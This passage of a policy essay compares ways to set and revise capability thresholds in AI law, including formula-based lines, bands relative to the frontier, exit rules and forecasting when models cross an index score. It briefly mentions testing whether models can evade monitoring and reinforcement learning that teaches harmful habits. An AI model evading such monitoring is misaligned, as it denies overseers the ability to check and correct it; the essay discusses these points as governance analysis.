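California's officials must review the law's definitions every year and may recommend a change in either direction, but only the legislature can make it. The European Commission can change its compute line by itself but has not done so after more than a year of debate. Having the power to revise a line therefore does not guarantee that officials will use it in time.

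Arnold and Bernardo identify three obstacles to updating thresholds. Companies fear sudden changes, legislators worry that an agency will extend its own powers, and agencies may lack the expertise to choose a new number. They recommend reviews on a fixed timetable, enough staff and data, and a clause in the law that limits what an update may cover. Such a clause could restrict updates to models that are the most advanced in at least one field or that materially increase a named risk. An agency could then lower a compute line without gaining power over every chatbot.

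### Lines that move by formula

A legislature can avoid repeated decisions by writing future changes into the law. For example, it could set a line on the Epoch index that rises automatically each year. Companies could then calculate the line years ahead, and officials would not have to resist lobbying over each revision.

The formula's weakness is that it assumes a rate of progress. In September 2024 the best model scored 137. If a legislature had put a line there and raised it by 6 points a year, matching the earlier trend, the line would have reached 149 by September 2026. More than 40 models had passed 149 by then. If the line instead rose by 14 points a year and progress slowed to 6, after two years it would be 16 points above the best model and cover no models.

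For training compute, the formula would probably have to lower the line. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, a line of 10²⁶ operations would have to fall to 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years to cover the same ability. The rate is uncertain and differs between developers, so an agency would still need to correct the formula regularly.

Formulas work better for adjusting sums of money than for keeping up with AI progress, because inflation has an official figure and the rate of AI progress does not. Arnold and Bernardo note that the final draft of SB 1047, an earlier California bill, adjusted for inflation but had no other means of updating.

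A formula can also move a line for the wrong reason. A model that can help a beginner make a biological weapon does not become safer just because two years have passed, so a line based on that danger should stay where it is unless society's defenses improve.

### Lines relative to the best model

A line can also move with the leading model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. The paper uses this definition to describe which systems need independent audits, but a law could use it to define a band.

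Under this rule, a model that matches the best in the world at release stays in the band for a year, however fast progress is, and one that is four months behind at release stays for eight months. The regulator would always have some models to examine, and the line would never be far out of date.

But an old model would leave the band even if it was still dangerous. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with Level 3 safeguards, as a precaution against chemical and biological weapons. The model scored 143 on the Epoch index. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had already scored about 145 on March 31, 2025, so by March 31, 2026, Opus 4 was more than a year behind. It would have left the band ten months after its release, even though its knowledge of biology had not changed.

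Brundage and colleagues' proposal avoids part of this problem because auditors would examine the whole company, including its security and its internal use of AI. An older model would probably stay under scrutiny as long as its developer kept building better ones. But a developer that fell behind would leave the group, even if it was still running a dangerous model.

A relative line also makes one company's duties depend on another's progress. If a competitor releases a much better model, a developer may lose duties without doing anything. Somebody has to decide whether the state of the art includes unreleased models. If it does, outsiders cannot work out where the line is.

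These faults matter less if the line determines only some of the duties. A relative line is a reasonable way to decide whose newest models should be examined most extensively for unfamiliar dangers. Security and safeguards against a known danger should depend on a fixed capability threshold.

### Limits that wait for safeguards

Under OpenAI's proposal, as described in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), companies would promise not to cross each capability limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Models would therefore stay within a band until that safety work was done.

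Kaplan supports shared measures but objects to relying on loss. A company under a loss limit could start with a smaller model and give it much more reinforcement learning. Anthropic has found that badly designed reinforcement learning tasks can teach a model harmful habits. A company could also make its loss look worse at almost no cost, since customers do not pay for low loss. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add composite scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up research.

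Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a simpler delay, in which a company would wait several days after training a new leading model before using it for AI research, to leave time for safety tests. Anthropic has also postponed the first stage of training for its next leading model by at least six weeks. At the usual rate, leading models gain less than 2 points on the Epoch index in six weeks, so a postponement of this length gives regulators little extra time unless other companies do the same or it leads to better safeguards.

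### Leaving a band

A schedule also needs rules for moving models and companies down. A model may leave a band because its developer has removed a dangerous ability, because officials have raised the line, or because nobody uses the model any more. A company may leave because its revenue or spending has fallen.

Lawmakers often set the threshold for leaving a class below the threshold for entering it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives a company earlier reporting deadlines once outside investors hold at least $700 million of its shares, but the company can leave that class only when the value of those shares falls below $560 million. The gap stops a company from moving in and out of the class with small changes in its share price.

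A model might enter an AI band at a score of 170 and leave it at 165. If a model entered with 171 and a recalculation of the index lowered its score to 168, its developer would still have the band's duties. The gap also makes cheating less attractive, since understating the score by 2 points would no longer take the model out of the band. The drawback is that the developers of two models scoring 168 could have different duties if only one of the models had once scored above 170.

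A law can also delay a company's exit from a tier by measuring its spending over a long period. If a company spent $1.2 billion on AI in equal monthly amounts over 36 months and then stopped, it would stay above the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion line for six months, until enough of the old spending had dropped out of the total. The bill has no similar exit from its lowest tier. A company that "has trained" a model above the compute line belongs there indefinitely, unless officials raise the line.

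Arnold and Bernardo suggest exempting a model that has fallen out of use, or one that has not contributed to a particular risk after months of deployment. Exempting a disused model is sensible if the developer still protects the weights. But months without harm are weak evidence that a model won't contribute to a rare disaster. If a model has a 1% chance each year of contributing to an attack, there is a 99.5% chance that it won't contribute to one in its first six months.

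Evidence about defenses would be more useful. A model that can find software flaws becomes less dangerous once companies have fixed them. There is no equally quick defense against the misuse of knowledge about pathogens, so an override for biology should last longer than one for cyberattacks.

### How much warning each design gives

Suppose a legislature bans models that score 180 or more on the Epoch index and imposes no duties below that. Officials would have to forecast when a model will reach 180. If they start from Fable 5.2's score of 174 in November 2026 and add 14 points a year, they get April 2027. If they instead extend Epoch AI's long-term trend, which put the expected record at 168 in November 2026, they get September 2027. Both methods are reasonable, but their forecasts are five months apart.

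Both dates are based only on models that companies have released. On Anthropic's version of the index, an internal model scored 186.3 in November, 6.9 points above Fable 5.2. If the gap is the same on the public version, that model would score about 181 and would already have crossed the line. Anthropic also had an internal model in September that scored higher than the one it released in November. A forecast based on public releases could therefore put the crossing months too late.

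With reporting bands at 160 and 170, OpenAI would have started reporting when GPT-5.5 Pro reached 162 in April 2026. By the time a model approached 180, officials would have known for months who was building the strongest systems, how quickly each company's scores were rising, and which tests had stopped being useful. But the duties would have to apply when a company starts using a model internally. If they began only at release, the regulator would not know about unreleased models, which the public forecast also leaves out.

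Reports from companies have limits too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential evidence about how much AI was speeding up the company's work. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help competitors. Both METR and Anthropic's own researchers remained very unsure how to interpret much of the evidence. A regulator would need the right to see such evidence in confidence, and staff who could judge it.

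Companies can publish some early indicators without waiting for a law. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three: how much of a company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. A law with a single line could require every leading developer to report these figures, along with the scores of its internal models. That would give officials much of the warning that bands provide, but only by placing a reporting duty on companies below the line, as the lowest band does.
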